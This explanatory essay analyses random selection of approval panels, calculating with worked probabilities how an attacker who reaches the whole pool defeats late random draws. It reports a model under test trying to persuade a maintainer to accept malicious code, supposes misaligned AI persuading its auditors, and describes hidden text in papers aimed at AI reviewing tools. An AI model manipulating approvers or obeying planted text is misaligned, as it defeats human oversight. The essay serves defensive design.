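# Why random selection of approvers fails when an attacker can reach the whole pool

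## Approval panels and the attack that random selection is meant to stop

An organisation that uses random selection of approvers allows a dangerous action only if several people approve it, and it picks them at random from a larger qualified group, usually shortly before they decide. Courts choose jurors in much the same way, and some digital payment systems use a lottery to choose the users who certify each batch of payments. Random selection is meant to stop an attacker from finding out in advance who will decide and then bribing, threatening or persuading them. An AI system that is good at persuasion may be able to influence the whole group before anyone is picked, so anyone who designs or judges such a scheme has to work out how much protection random selection still gives.

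### Why nobody should approve alone

The best-known rule of this kind protects nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013) sets out a Two-Person Concept to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or its critical parts. In Minuteman launch centres, each of the two operators holds a key, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both at once. The Air Force's wording covers both mistakes and sabotage, as do most civilian versions of the rule.

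Computer security took up the idea in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it separation of privilege. They argued that a lock with two keys is sturdier than a lock with one, because the owner can give the keys to different people or organisations. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it (reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005).

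Administrators tend to give a plainer reason for involving more than one person. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, starts from the principle that two people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, lists "dual authorization", which requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive command before the system carries it out, as a defence against insiders in its catalogue of security controls. *Design for Least Privilege*, by the Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, calls the same arrangement multi-party authorisation and explains that an outsider who has taken over one employee's account must then either take over a second person's account or devise a change innocent-looking enough to pass a colleague's review.

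The argument from collusion works well against conspirators, who have to find each other and trust each other to keep quiet. It is much weaker against deception, because two approvers misled by the same attacker need not have met, and each may sincerely believe the decision is right.

### Pool, panel and approval rule

Three choices define a scheme of this sort. The organisation chooses an approver pool of N people whom it may ask for approvals, a smaller panel of k people from that pool to ask about each request, and a rule for turning the panel's answers into a decision.

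The strictest common rule requires every panel member to approve, so a single refusal stops the request. A majority rule requires more than half to approve. On a panel of three, an attacker who wants a harmful request to pass must win over all three members under the strictest rule but only two under a majority rule.

A strict approval rule, though, lets one absent or overcautious member block a sound request, and an attacker who wants to prevent something, such as an emergency shutdown, needs to win over only one member. Delay can also do harm. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public safety depends on an immediate response, and the Air Force allows crews to break its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon.

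This arithmetic means little if the members cannot in practice refuse. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from somebody standing over the desk, and they see little value in a system where nobody can say no. They suggest letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards, or having independent auditors check some or all of the approvals.

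### Why the organisation draws the panel by lot, and late

If the person making a request chooses the panel, they will probably choose friendly approvers. Transparency International's *Approaches, tools and solutions*, a guide to reducing corruption in the courts, recommends electronic systems that assign cases to judges at random, so that nobody can pick a pliant one. People who always approve together have time to collude, so NIST suggests rotating the duty. But an attacker can read any rota that staff can read, and so learn in advance who will be on duty. Random selection prevents the requester from choosing the panel and leaves no rota to read.

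Random selection is not enough if the draw happens too early. If an organisation holds a fair draw on Monday for a decision on Friday, the attacker may know by Monday afternoon whom to approach, and has four days to do it. Late selection means drawing the panel shortly before the decision, so that nobody can know its members earlier. The attacker then has to guess whom to bribe, threaten or persuade, and most of the effort goes on people who never serve.

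Athens, Florence and Venice all chose officials by lot, a practice called sortition, but its logic is perhaps easiest to see in a modern computing system. *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016) describes a digital ledger, a shared record of payments that its users maintain without a central authority. A small group of users, chosen at random, certifies each new batch of payments. Chen and Micali assume an attacker who can corrupt any user instantly. If the group were announced even moments before the vote, such an attacker would corrupt all of its members before they voted.

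So in this design, nobody announces who was chosen. Each chosen user learns of the role privately and publishes a message with proof of having been chosen. The attacker can then identify and corrupt that user at once, but nobody can retract the message. A new group handles each further step.

This protection depends on a mostly honest pool. Chen and Micali require that honest users hold at least two thirds of the money in the system or, where membership is restricted, that two thirds of the users are honest. Their attacker can corrupt any small group at will but never a third of the whole pool. Under that limit, a random draw from a mostly honest pool produces a mostly honest panel. The design does not cover what makes the pool honest.

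The draw also has to be sound. For committees of computers, *Blockchain Scalability and Security* (2022) requires that members be hard for outsiders to predict, that an attacker can't easily steer the choice towards machines it already controls, and that every candidate have the same chance. Otherwise, an attacker would concentrate on the candidates chosen most often. An office can break these conditions without noticing. If its software draws only from people on shift, an attacker who files a request at three in the morning may reduce the pool from dozens of people to the four on duty.

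### Influencing chosen people, or influencing everyone

Late selection protects against targeted influence, in which an attacker picks out particular approvers and tries to sway them. Bribery and blackmail nearly always take this form. Somebody has to find the right person, learn what that person wants or fears, and make contact, and each approach carries a risk that the target will report it. Working through an entire pool this way would be slow, expensive and very likely to be discovered.

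AI systems have already tried to influence specific people. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in an *Incident Report* that a model under test, with some of its safety filters switched off, had tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Google classes code review, in which a second person checks a change to a program before it is accepted, as a form of multi-party authorisation, so the maintainer was in effect an approver. Maintainers of public projects are publicly named, and this one was not chosen at random for the review, so the model could identify the person it had to persuade.

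Pool-wide influence affects all or most eligible approvers, regardless of whom the organisation later selects. It usually comes through a shared channel, which is a news source, tool, assistant or document through which an attacker can influence many approvers at once. For example, an attacker could place an article in a trade newsletter that the whole department reads, or a doctored risk assessment in a shared folder.

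Shared hardware creates a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues say the key weakness of multi-party authorisation in large organisations is that all the parties use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can break into one machine may be able to break into several or all of them. Google therefore required a further confirmation for very risky operations on a different and more tightly secured device, such as a phone. This protects against a compromised computer, but not against an approver who has come to believe something false and confirms the operation on both devices.

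Propaganda and advertising have long influenced whole populations, but they send everyone roughly the same message. Answering each person's particular doubts took a human's time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that conversational AI helps to remove this bottleneck of limited human workers. A model can hold separate conversations with every member of a pool of approvers on the same afternoon, and such a pool is tiny compared with the audience of a political campaign.

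Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI swarms could manipulate beliefs across whole populations with new scale and precision. According to *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (UBC News, 2026), an account of the article from a university where some of its authors work, groups of AI personas can coordinate in real time and keep one consistent story across thousands of accounts. The article does not measure an attack on approvers, but this coordination would matter to a panel because an approver who doubts a claim and looks for a second opinion online may find the same claim from an apparently unrelated person.

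An attacker may also reach approvers more directly, through the assistant they use at work. Someone who has to judge a long technical request will naturally ask an assistant to summarise it, look up the background, or draft the reasons for the decision. *Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study of people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant, cites earlier experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted both the opinions people put into their text and the attitudes they held afterwards, often without the writers noticing. An attacker who controls such an assistant does not need to find out who is on the panel, because the members bring the request to the assistant themselves.

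The attacker may be an AI system itself rather than a person using one. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with misaligned objectives, meaning aims their developers did not intend, could use persuasion on the people who audit them. A panel deciding whether an AI system may take a risky step could then be receiving advice from that same system.

Being able to reach people cheaply doesn't mean being able to change their decisions, and the evidence on whether AI can change them is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. But Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot that covertly argued for a political position over two months barely changed its users' views.

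### Sixty approvers, three drawn

Suppose an organisation has 60 eligible approvers (N = 60), and someone submits a harmful request, meaning one that an approver who fully understood it would refuse. The organisation picks three approvers at random (k = 3), so each person has a one-in-twenty chance of being on the panel. The action goes ahead only if all three approve.

Pool size is the easiest of the relevant quantities to find, since the organisation can count the names on its list. Reach, written r, is the share of the pool exposed to the attacker's influence. If the attacker plants a story in a newsletter and 45 of the 60 people in the pool read it, r is 45/60, or 0.75. The time of the draw determines how long the attacker has between learning the three names and those people making their decision.

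If three approvers are drawn at random from a pool of 60, an attacker who can work on only three people and knows nothing about the draw has a one in 34,220 chance of picking the right three. If the names leak a week early, the attacker doesn't need to guess. An attacker who has spent the past month influencing all 60 through an assistant they share doesn't need to guess either, because that influence has already reached any three who are chosen, however late the draw.

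Some of those people may well still refuse, and under this rule one refusal is enough to block approval. The questions are how likely it is that all three approve, and whether enlarging the pool, cutting the attacker's reach, or drawing the panel later would lower that chance most.

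## Calculating the chance that a drawn panel is compromised

A panel is compromised when enough of its members will approve a harmful request for the action to go ahead. The chance of this depends on how many approvers the attacker has won over, the sizes of the pool and the panel, and the approval rule. It differs greatly between an attacker who has won over a handful of approvers and one whose influence has reached the whole pool.

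### When the attacker has won over part of the pool

Suppose the attacker has won over m of the 60 approvers before the draw. Those m people will approve the harmful request and everyone else will refuse it. The organisation draws three people and needs all of them to approve.

If m = 15, the chance that the first name drawn is one of the attacker's people is 15/60. If it is, 14 of them remain among 59 names, so the chance for the second name is 14/59. If that one is too, the chance for the third is 13/58. Multiplying the three fractions gives a 1.3% chance that all three are the attacker's people.

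Counting panels leads to the same figure and works for any numbers. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k people that one can form from n people. From 60 approvers one can form C(60, 3) = (60 × 59 × 58) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 34,220 different panels of three, and a fair draw makes them all equally likely. From the attacker's 15 people one can form C(15, 3) = 455. The chance that the panel consists entirely of the attacker's people is 455 / 34,220, or in general:

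C(m, k) / C(N, k)

The table applies this to the 60 approvers. Its last column gives the attacker's chance under a majority rule, where a panel with two of the attacker's people and one other is also compromised. With m = 15, there are 4,725 such panels, in addition to the 455 made up entirely of the attacker's people.

| People won over (m) | Panels made up only of them | Chance that all three approve | Chance that at least two approve |
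|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.003% (1 in 34,220) | 0.5% |
| 6 | 20 | 0.06% | 2.4% |
| 15 | 455 | 1.3% | 15.1% |
| 30 | 4,060 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 45 | 14,190 | 41.5% | 84.9% |
| 60 | 34,220 | 100% | 100% |

When all three panel members must approve, an attacker who has bribed only a few people in the pool is unlikely to control the panel. Bribing six people out of 60, which would be very hard, gives a chance of about 1 in 1,700. But the chance rises steeply as the attacker bribes more people. Going from 15 to 30 multiplies it by about nine.

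A quick estimate skips the combinations and raises the attacker's share of the pool to the power k. *Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021), a study of how well small random committees stand in for a large group of voters, notes that the exact figure never exceeds this estimate. For 15 people out of 60 and a panel of three, the shortcut gives 1.6% instead of 1.3%, which slightly overstates the risk.

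Many organisations draw in two stages, for example by putting ten people on call for the week and then picking three of them for each request. Granström and Olsson (2026), in *The Power of Random Choice*, a thesis on randomly chosen committees that vouch for shared records, prove that the extra stage doesn't change the chance that every final member is corrupt. It is still C(m, k) / C(N, k), with N the whole pool, as long as the shortlist is random and long enough to fill the panel. Their result assumes that the attacker has finished corrupting people before the first stage. An attacker who sees the list of ten on Monday can spend the rest of the week targeting only those ten.

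The table gives the risk for one request. An attacker who can resubmit a refused request gets a new panel each time, and at 1.3% per attempt, 52 attempts give a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), a design for an online arbitration court that draws its jurors at random, blocks the simplest version of this attack. The system accepts one random value per dispute and rejects a request for a second, so nobody can keep drawing until a friendly jury appears. An office would need some equivalent, such as sending a reworded request back to the people who refused it.

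### When the influence reaches everyone

Pool-wide influence needs a different calculation because the attacker no longer knows which approvers it has won over. Every approver has read the planted story or used the doctored assistant, and each may or may not fall for it. The conversion rate, s, is the chance that an approver reached by the influence approves a harmful request.

Suppose that s is the same for everybody and that the approvers fall for the story independently of each other, which is a generous assumption when they all read the same thing. Whichever three people the organisation draws, the first approves with chance s, the second with chance s and the third with chance s. The chance that all of them approve is:

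s × s × s, or s^k for a panel of k

With s = 0.6, this chance is 21.6%. The formula does not include the size of the pool, so the chance is the same for 6, 60 or 6,000 approvers.

If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of converting each person in the pool, drawing a panel of three from 6,000 people is no safer on average than drawing it from six, though it may feel safer. The pool size changes how much the outcome varies from one attack to the next. In a pool of six, the attacker will sometimes convert two people or fewer, so that no panel can be fully compromised, and sometimes all six, so that every panel is. Weighting C(m, 3) / C(6, 3) by the probability of each number of converts, m, gives an average of exactly 21.6%. In a pool of 6,000, the number of converts will nearly always be close to 3,600, which also gives a chance of almost exactly 21.6%.

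The formula doesn't depend on when the panel is drawn, either. At the same conversion rate, a panel named a month ahead would have the same 21.6% chance of letting the request through.

Most real cases lie between the two calculations, because the influence gets to some of the pool and people make mistakes without any help. The base rate, written b, is the chance that an approver whom nobody has influenced approves a harmful request. With reach r, the compromised share of the pool, meaning the share that would approve the harmful request, is on average:

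f = r·s + (1 − r)·b

Suppose that the attacker reaches 45 of the 60 approvers, that s is 0.6, and that an approver the attacker doesn't reach approves one harmful request in fifty. Then f = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.455, and the chance that all three members approve is about f^3, or 9.4%. (It is 9.3% once we account for the organisation not drawing the same person twice.) Without the attack, f would be 0.02 and the chance would be eight in a million.

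Reach and conversion multiply, so halving either has nearly the same effect. An attacker who reaches everyone with an unconvincing story (s = 0.3) gets through 2.7% of the time, and one who reaches half the pool with a convincing story (s = 0.6) gets through about 2.6% of the time. A defender can therefore reduce whichever is easier.

### How much protection the draw adds

The protection from random selection is the chance that the panel is compromised when the attacker knows its members in advance, minus the chance that it is compromised when the organisation draws it at random after the attacker has acted.

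In *Fait Accompli Committee Selection*, a paper on digital ledgers, Gaži, Kiayias and Russell assume that the attacker fully knows the selection procedure and decides whom to corrupt before the selection. They call corrupting the members of a predictable committee in advance a precognition attack, and they treat randomness as the obvious remedy.

Take an attacker with a conversion rate of 0.6, and leave the base rate out for simplicity. If it knows the panel, it needs to reach only three people, and it succeeds 21.6% of the time. If it doesn't, its success depends on how much of the pool it can reach:

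- An attacker who can reach 3 people succeeds about six times in a million, so the draw takes away practically all of the 21.6%.
- An attacker who can reach 15 succeeds 0.3% of the time, and the protection is 21.3 percentage points.
- An attacker who can reach 45 succeeds 9.0% of the time, and the protection is down to 12.6 points.
- An attacker who can reach all 60 succeeds 21.6% of the time, exactly as often as if it had known the names.

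In the last case, random selection gives no protection. The draw is still fair, but the attacker does not need to know who will be drawn.

This result holds only if knowing the names wouldn't make the attacker more persuasive, and often it would. An attacker who knows the three members can research their histories, spend a month on them, or add a bribe. Suppose this raises the conversion rate from 0.6 to 0.8. A known panel then falls 51.2% of the time and a drawn panel 21.6% of the time, so the draw lowers the risk by 29.6 percentage points even though the attacker has reached everybody. In general, when the attacker reaches the whole pool, drawing a panel of k members lowers the risk by the conversion rate for known members raised to the power k, minus the ordinary conversion rate raised to the power k. This protection shrinks as the attacker becomes able to give every approver the attention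 it would have given to three.

An AI system that can talk to all sixty approvers at once therefore has less to gain from knowing who is on the panel than a human conspirator with limited time. An organisation would have to test whether such a system is more persuasive when it concentrates on known individuals, because the value of the random draw depends largely on the answer.

Anyone judging a scheme needs to know the remaining risk as well as the protection. If approvers are hard to fool and s is only 0.05, an attacker who has reached everyone succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts, with or without a draw, so the risk is low although the protection is zero. Even with the 29.6 points of protection above, the attacker has a better than one-in-five chance of success.

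### When a larger pool helps

Adding people to the pool works very well against an attacker who can afford to win over only a fixed number of them. If each approver costs $1,000 to win over, in bribes or working time, an attacker with $15,000 can win over 15 people however large the pool is. With 60 approvers, the chance that the attacker has won over all three members of a randomly drawn panel is 1.3%. With 120 it is 0.16%, and with 600 it is about 1 in 79,000. For a panel of three, doubling the pool cuts the risk to roughly an eighth.

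The calculation changes if the cost per person falls to $100. The same budget now covers 150 people, which is more than everyone in a pool of 60 or 120, and an organisation with 600 approvers is back to a risk of 1.5%. At $25 a head the attacker can afford all 600. The budget divided by the cost per person gives the number of people the attacker can win over, and a larger pool reduces the risk only once it exceeds that number. As the cost nears zero, the number outgrows any pool an organisation could recruit. (Where real costs lie is a matter for measurement. The dollar figures here only show how the calculation works.)

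*Blockchain Scalability and Security* contains a proof that larger pools help committees of computers if the attacker controls a fixed number of machines, however large the network grows. The number is fixed because each machine takes resources and the attacker's are limited. Under that assumption, the chance of a captured committee tends to zero as the network grows. Research on bribery needs a similar limit. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) notes that an attacker with unlimited money can break any system whose participants respond to money, and therefore gives its attacker a budget. It adds that a result proved against a small budget is weak, because it holds only against poorer attackers.

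A larger pool also has to be one where the attacker's members are unlikely to be drawn together. *Blockchain Scalability and Security* simulated 200 hostile machines trying to capture committees of about 20 in networks of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 machines. When each committee came from two random places in the network's address space, the chance that the attacker captured at least one committee in a round fell from 25% to 8% to 2.6% as the network grew. When each committee came from a single place, the chance was at least 80% at every size, because hostile machines could cluster at neighbouring addresses and fill a whole committee, and a larger network also ran more committees for them to land in.

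An organisation can make the same mistake by drawing whole teams. Suppose the 60 approvers work in 20 teams of three, and the attacker has won over every member of five teams, or 15 people. If the organisation draws three individuals, the chance that all three are compromised is 1.3%. If it draws one team because that is easier to schedule, the chance is 5 in 20, or 25%.

### More approvers, under two rules

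The other obvious way to strengthen the scheme is to ask more people about each request. Whether this helps depends on the approval rule and on the compromised share f. The next table shows the chance that a harmful request passes when 40% of the pool is compromised and when 60% is, again treating approvers as independent. (A panel of 101 would of course need a larger pool than 60.)

| Panel size | f = 0.4, all must approve | f = 0.4, majority | f = 0.6, all must approve | f = 0.6, majority |
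|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% | 35.2% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 0.004% | 24.7% | 0.4% | 75.3% |
| 101 | practically 0 | about 2% | practically 0 | about 98% |

If every member must approve, each extra member multiplies the risk by f, which is less than one, so a larger panel is always safer. Under a majority rule, a larger panel is safer when f is below one half and riskier when f is above it.

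This is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem in reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, a larger group makes a wrong majority more likely. A panel of three from a pool that is 60% compromised will sometimes refuse because at least two of its members happen to come from the other 40%. A panel of 101 will rarely have an uncompromised majority.

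Schuh finds the same pattern in *Accord*, where a losing party can appeal to a larger jury, first of 7, then of 15 and finally of 31. When the attacker holds less than half of the deposits that determine who gets drawn, larger juries push its chance of winning towards zero. Above half, they "harden it toward certainty", and at exactly half, its chance is 50% whatever the jury's size. If 60% of the pool is compromised, the attacker has about a 65% chance of winning before the first jury, and each appeal by an honest party raises that chance, to about 71%, 79% and then 87%. An organisation has the same problem if it sends disputed approvals to a bigger committee that decides by majority vote.

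Other thresholds work the same way, with the turning point at the share of votes the rule requires. Under a two-thirds rule, a pool that is 60% compromised is below that point, so larger panels help. The chance that a harmful request passes falls from 65% with three members to 29% with 30 and about 10% with 99.

Requiring every member to approve takes a larger panel as f rises. Bringing the risk below one in a thousand takes 6 members if f is 0.3, 14 if it is 0.6, and 66 if it is 0.9, which is more than the 60 people in the pool. Larger panels also stop more legitimate requests. If each member wrongly refuses one legitimate request in twenty, a panel of three passes 86% of them and a panel of 14 passes only 49%. Staff who have half their legitimate requests refused will look for a way around the panel.

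### The cap that the security proofs assume

The arithmetic of approval panels closely matches the theory of committee selection in cryptography, which is used to work out how large a random committee must be before a larger system can trust it. *NOMAI* (2026), a paper on training a machine-learning model on many users' data, treats the choice of committees as a draw without replacement from N users, a fixed share of whom are corrupt, meaning that the attacker controls them. According to *Wonderboom* (2026), Ethereum, one of the largest digital ledgers, uses committees of at least 128 because such a calculation gives a committee of that size only a negligible chance of a two-thirds corrupt majority.

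These results hold because a random sample resembles the population it comes from. On average, the compromised share of the panel equals the compromised share of the pool, whatever their sizes. A panel of three from a pool with f = 0.6 will have 1.8 compromised members on average. A larger panel's share tends to be closer to the pool's, and a panel made up of the entire pool matches it exactly. Gaži and colleagues describe a good committee as one whose proportion of corrupt members differs only slightly from the population's, and show that the chance of a large difference shrinks exponentially as the committee grows.

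Meir and colleagues want a small committee to decide as the whole population would have, and they prove that a randomly chosen one comes close to doing so for any number of voters. But if an attacker has shifted what the population thinks, a committee that represents it faithfully will carry that shift into its decision.

The chance then depends on how much of the pool is corrupt before the draw, and the proofs assume a limit on that share. Gaži and colleagues assume it is below one half. *Giskard* (2026), a scheme for training models across many machines, needs it to be below one quarter by some margin, and requires larger committees as the margin narrows. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) considers a pool of jurors with a fixed number of colluders. If the colluders make up less than half the pool, the chance that they sway a majority falls exponentially with the size of the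 jury.

The chance of drawing a compromised panel depends heavily on the cap on the corrupt share of the population. Gaži and colleagues find that when one-third of the population is corrupt, the attacker gets at least half the seats on a committee of 30 about 4% of the time. If 60% were corrupt, that chance would rise to about 90%.

The second comes from Granström and Olsson, who assume that 30% of participants are malicious and calculate how many endorsements a system must require to keep its chance of failure to 1 in 2^128. If one honest endorser can block a false record, as under an all-must-approve rule, the system needs 74 endorsements, whether the population is ten thousand, a hundred thousand or a billion. If a majority of the endorsers must be honest, it needs 888 for ten thousand people and 984 for a billion. With the malicious share fixed, making the pool a hundred thousand times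 larger makes little difference.

In digital ledgers, there is a reason to believe that an attacker's share of the pool is capped. A participant's chance of selection usually depends on the money it has put in, so an attacker who wants a third or a half of the pool has to buy it. Schuh concludes that nobody should use a court to decide anything worth more than it would cost to capture the jury, whether by buying up deposits or by bribing jurors, whichever is cheaper. Approvers in an office have no such deposit. If the cheapest way to win them over is one persuasive story in a shared channel, the limit is what that story costs to produce, which may be far below the value of whatever the panel guards.

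An organisation therefore can't assume a cap on f and has to estimate it. Its approvers' record on routine requests isn't enough for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who are usually right can be mostly wrong on particular kinds of case, such as trials where lying witnesses seem honest. An approver who correctly judges 98 of every 100 routine requests may do much worse on requests that an attacker has spent a month preparing people to accept, and the formula should use the figure for those requests.

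## Measuring how much of the pool an attacker can reach

To estimate the compromised share of its pool, an organisation has to start with reach, r. When an attacker tries to influence the whole pool, r depends on what the approvers read and which tools they use. The organisation can learn most of this from subscription lists, usage logs and a short questionnaire.

An approver counts as reached if they would be exposed to the attacker's influence before voting if selected. This includes influence contained in the request itself, which panel members see only after the draw.

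### Four channels to check

For every shared channel, the organisation needs to know who can change its content, what share of the approvers use it, and whether those approvers would notice a change.

Public media and feeds are the easiest channels to get into, because anyone can publish an article, pay to promote a post or send a message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reported that political campaigns were using bots to hold personalised text exchanges with thousands of potential voters at once. But any single item reaches few approvers unless it appears somewhere most of them look, such as their trade newsletter. Approvers have no earlier version of a new article to compare it with, so they can only catch a false one by noticing that its claims are wrong, which people seem to be bad at. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's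 claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied to them.

Any colleague with editing rights can change workplace tools such as shared folders, dashboards, the internal wiki and the request tracker. So can an attacker who has taken over such a colleague's account or the company that supplies the software. Access logs show how many approvers open each tool. Many of these tools keep a version history, but someone needs a reason to check it.

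More people can influence an employer-supplied AI assistant than most of its users realise. The developer can change the model, the employer's administrators can change its standing instructions, and anyone who can add a file to the material it searches can affect some of its answers. Users normally see none of this, and because the assistant's wording varies from day to day anyway, a changed answer doesn't stand out.

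The requester, who may be the attacker, controls the request document. Whoever is drawn for the panel reads it, so it reaches every approver by design. Selecting the panel late doesn't prevent this, because the document arrives after the draw. Panel members at least know that the document comes from someone who wants approval, and they can read it with that in mind.

### How many people share one assistant

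The largest figures for a shared AI assistant in government come from the U.S. Defense Department, which opened GenAI.mil to its staff in December 2025. By the following September, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. In January 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI.

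The headline of Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), published a day later, gives a higher number. The number of users in one week can't exceed the 1.7 million who have ever used it, so one figure was probably out of date or the officials were counting different things. At the Pentagon's rates, 10 approvers in a pool of 60 would use it almost daily, 34 would have used it at some time, and 40 would use it in a given week, based on the headline's figure.

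Usage is similar at large firms. JPMorgan Chase told CNBC in September 2025 that about 250,000 employees had access to its in-house assistant, LLM Suite, and that roughly half of them used it daily or almost daily. At that rate, about 30 people in a pool of 60 would use an assistant that often.

These figures describe whole workforces, including people whose jobs involve little reading or writing. Approvers spend their time judging documents, so they may well use an assistant more than the average employee. An organisation should measure assistant use in its own pool, including whether people use it for approvals, because someone who only uses it to translate emails gives the attacker little opportunity to influence their decisions.

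The share of the pool an attacker can reach also depends on how long the change stays in place. If an approver uses the assistant on a fraction p of working days, the chance that they use it at least once in d working days is 1 − (1 − p)^d. Someone who uses it one working day in five has a 20% chance of encountering a change that lasts one working day, 59% if it lasts four and 89% if it lasts ten.

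People on the same platform may use different models. The Pentagon's platform offered Google's Gemini from early on, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that ChatGPT and Grok had been added. An attacker who changed one of these models would reach only the people who chose it, but changing instructions or files that all three models use would reach everyone on the platform.

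Secure networks keep outsiders away from the assistant but don't necessarily separate its users from the common supplier. Harper quotes a senior official who said the department would extend the same kind of frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. A flaw a developer had built into a model, on purpose or by accident, would come with the model.

### One change that reaches every user

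Two incidents in the spring of 2025 showed how quickly a single change can spread. On 14 May someone changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed its review process for prompt edits. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from editing them without review.

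The other incident was an accident. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later, after many users complained. In checks before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it.

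The two cases support a high estimate of r for the assistant, because one edit can reach every user and the supplier's own review may fail to catch it. They are more encouraging about detection, since users noticed Grok's behaviour the same day and GPT-4o's within days. But both changes showed up in conversations on every sort of subject, in front of millions of people, whereas an attacker targeting one panel would want a change that affected only answers about one kind of request.

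Suppose each approver who sees an altered answer has a 5% chance of spotting and reporting it, independently of the others. If 34 approvers see altered answers, the chance that nobody reports one is about 17%. If only the three panel members see them, it is about 86%. An attacker who alters the answers many approvers see is therefore much more likely to be discovered than one whose change stays dormant until the request comes in, so defenders should worry more about dormant changes.

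### The case of the hidden text in research papers

Academic peer review resembles an approval panel. A journal or conference assigns a few reviewers to each paper, and the authors don't choose them and usually don't learn their names. This is partly to stop authors from pressuring the people who judge their work.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 papers on a public preprint site, by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries, containing text hidden from human readers. The text was meant to get a favourable review from any AI tool a reviewer might use. The authors did not need to know who the reviewers were, because the paper would go to all of them.

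ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, found a handful of cases among the papers it had accepted. It declared hidden text of this kind scientific misconduct, even though its rules barred reviewers from using AI to write their reviews, and compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to accept one. It did not remove the papers, because the conference was about a week away and it judged that penalty too severe. One author told Nikkei that the text was a counter to lazy reviewers who use AI, and ICML did allow hidden text whose only purpose is to detect such use.

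The influence works only on reviewers who give the paper to an AI tool, so r here is the share who do. That share is large. In a survey of about 1,600 researchers that the publisher Frontiers released in December 2025, more than half said they had used AI tools in reviewing. An approval scheme that bans assistants can't assume that r through the assistant is zero either. It will get a more accurate estimate from an anonymous questionnaire than from assuming that everyone follows the ban.

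The case also shows that people can influence an assistant's output without access to the assistant. These authors had no access to the reviewers' AI tools, but they could expect some reviewers to feed their document to one.

### Exposure and taking the message in

A newsletter sent to sixty people reaches only those who read it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's idea that voters must first receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly tested the second step, because researchers pay people to sit through the message.

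Reach should count the people who take in the attacker's message, and the conversion rate should be the share of them who then do what the attacker wants. If a newsletter goes to all 60 approvers, 24 of them read the planted story, and 60% of those readers would then approve the harmful request, the attacker has won over about 14 people. Applying the 60% to the whole mailing list would overestimate this as 36. An organisation can estimate reach by asking approvers, a week after an issue goes out, what the main story was.

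Chen and colleagues put a price on the first step by trying three ways of getting people to talk to a political chatbot:

- They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. With computing costs, that is $3.68 a conversation.
- They added an offer of $1 for taking part, which brought the cost down to $2.64.
- They estimated $2.39 for recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.

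If every hundred conversations produce five extra supporters, as the researchers assumed from their own experiments, each persuaded voter costs between $48 and $74, depending on the method, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising.

The comparison with advertising is less reliable than it looks because it depends on two choices, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in an experiment would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%. They also assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. With the median answer of 14%, their formula gives about $7 per persuaded voter for advertising, which would make the chatbot more expensive.

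An attacker also cannot buy approvers at these prices. An advertiser pays for whichever voters happen to respond, out of millions, while the attacker needs people from a list of 60. The response rate is therefore more useful to a defender than the price. In the paid version of the Meta experiment, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote two or more messages to the chatbot. At that rate, if an attacker invited all 60 approvers to chat, the expected number who would write two or more messages is about 0.5.

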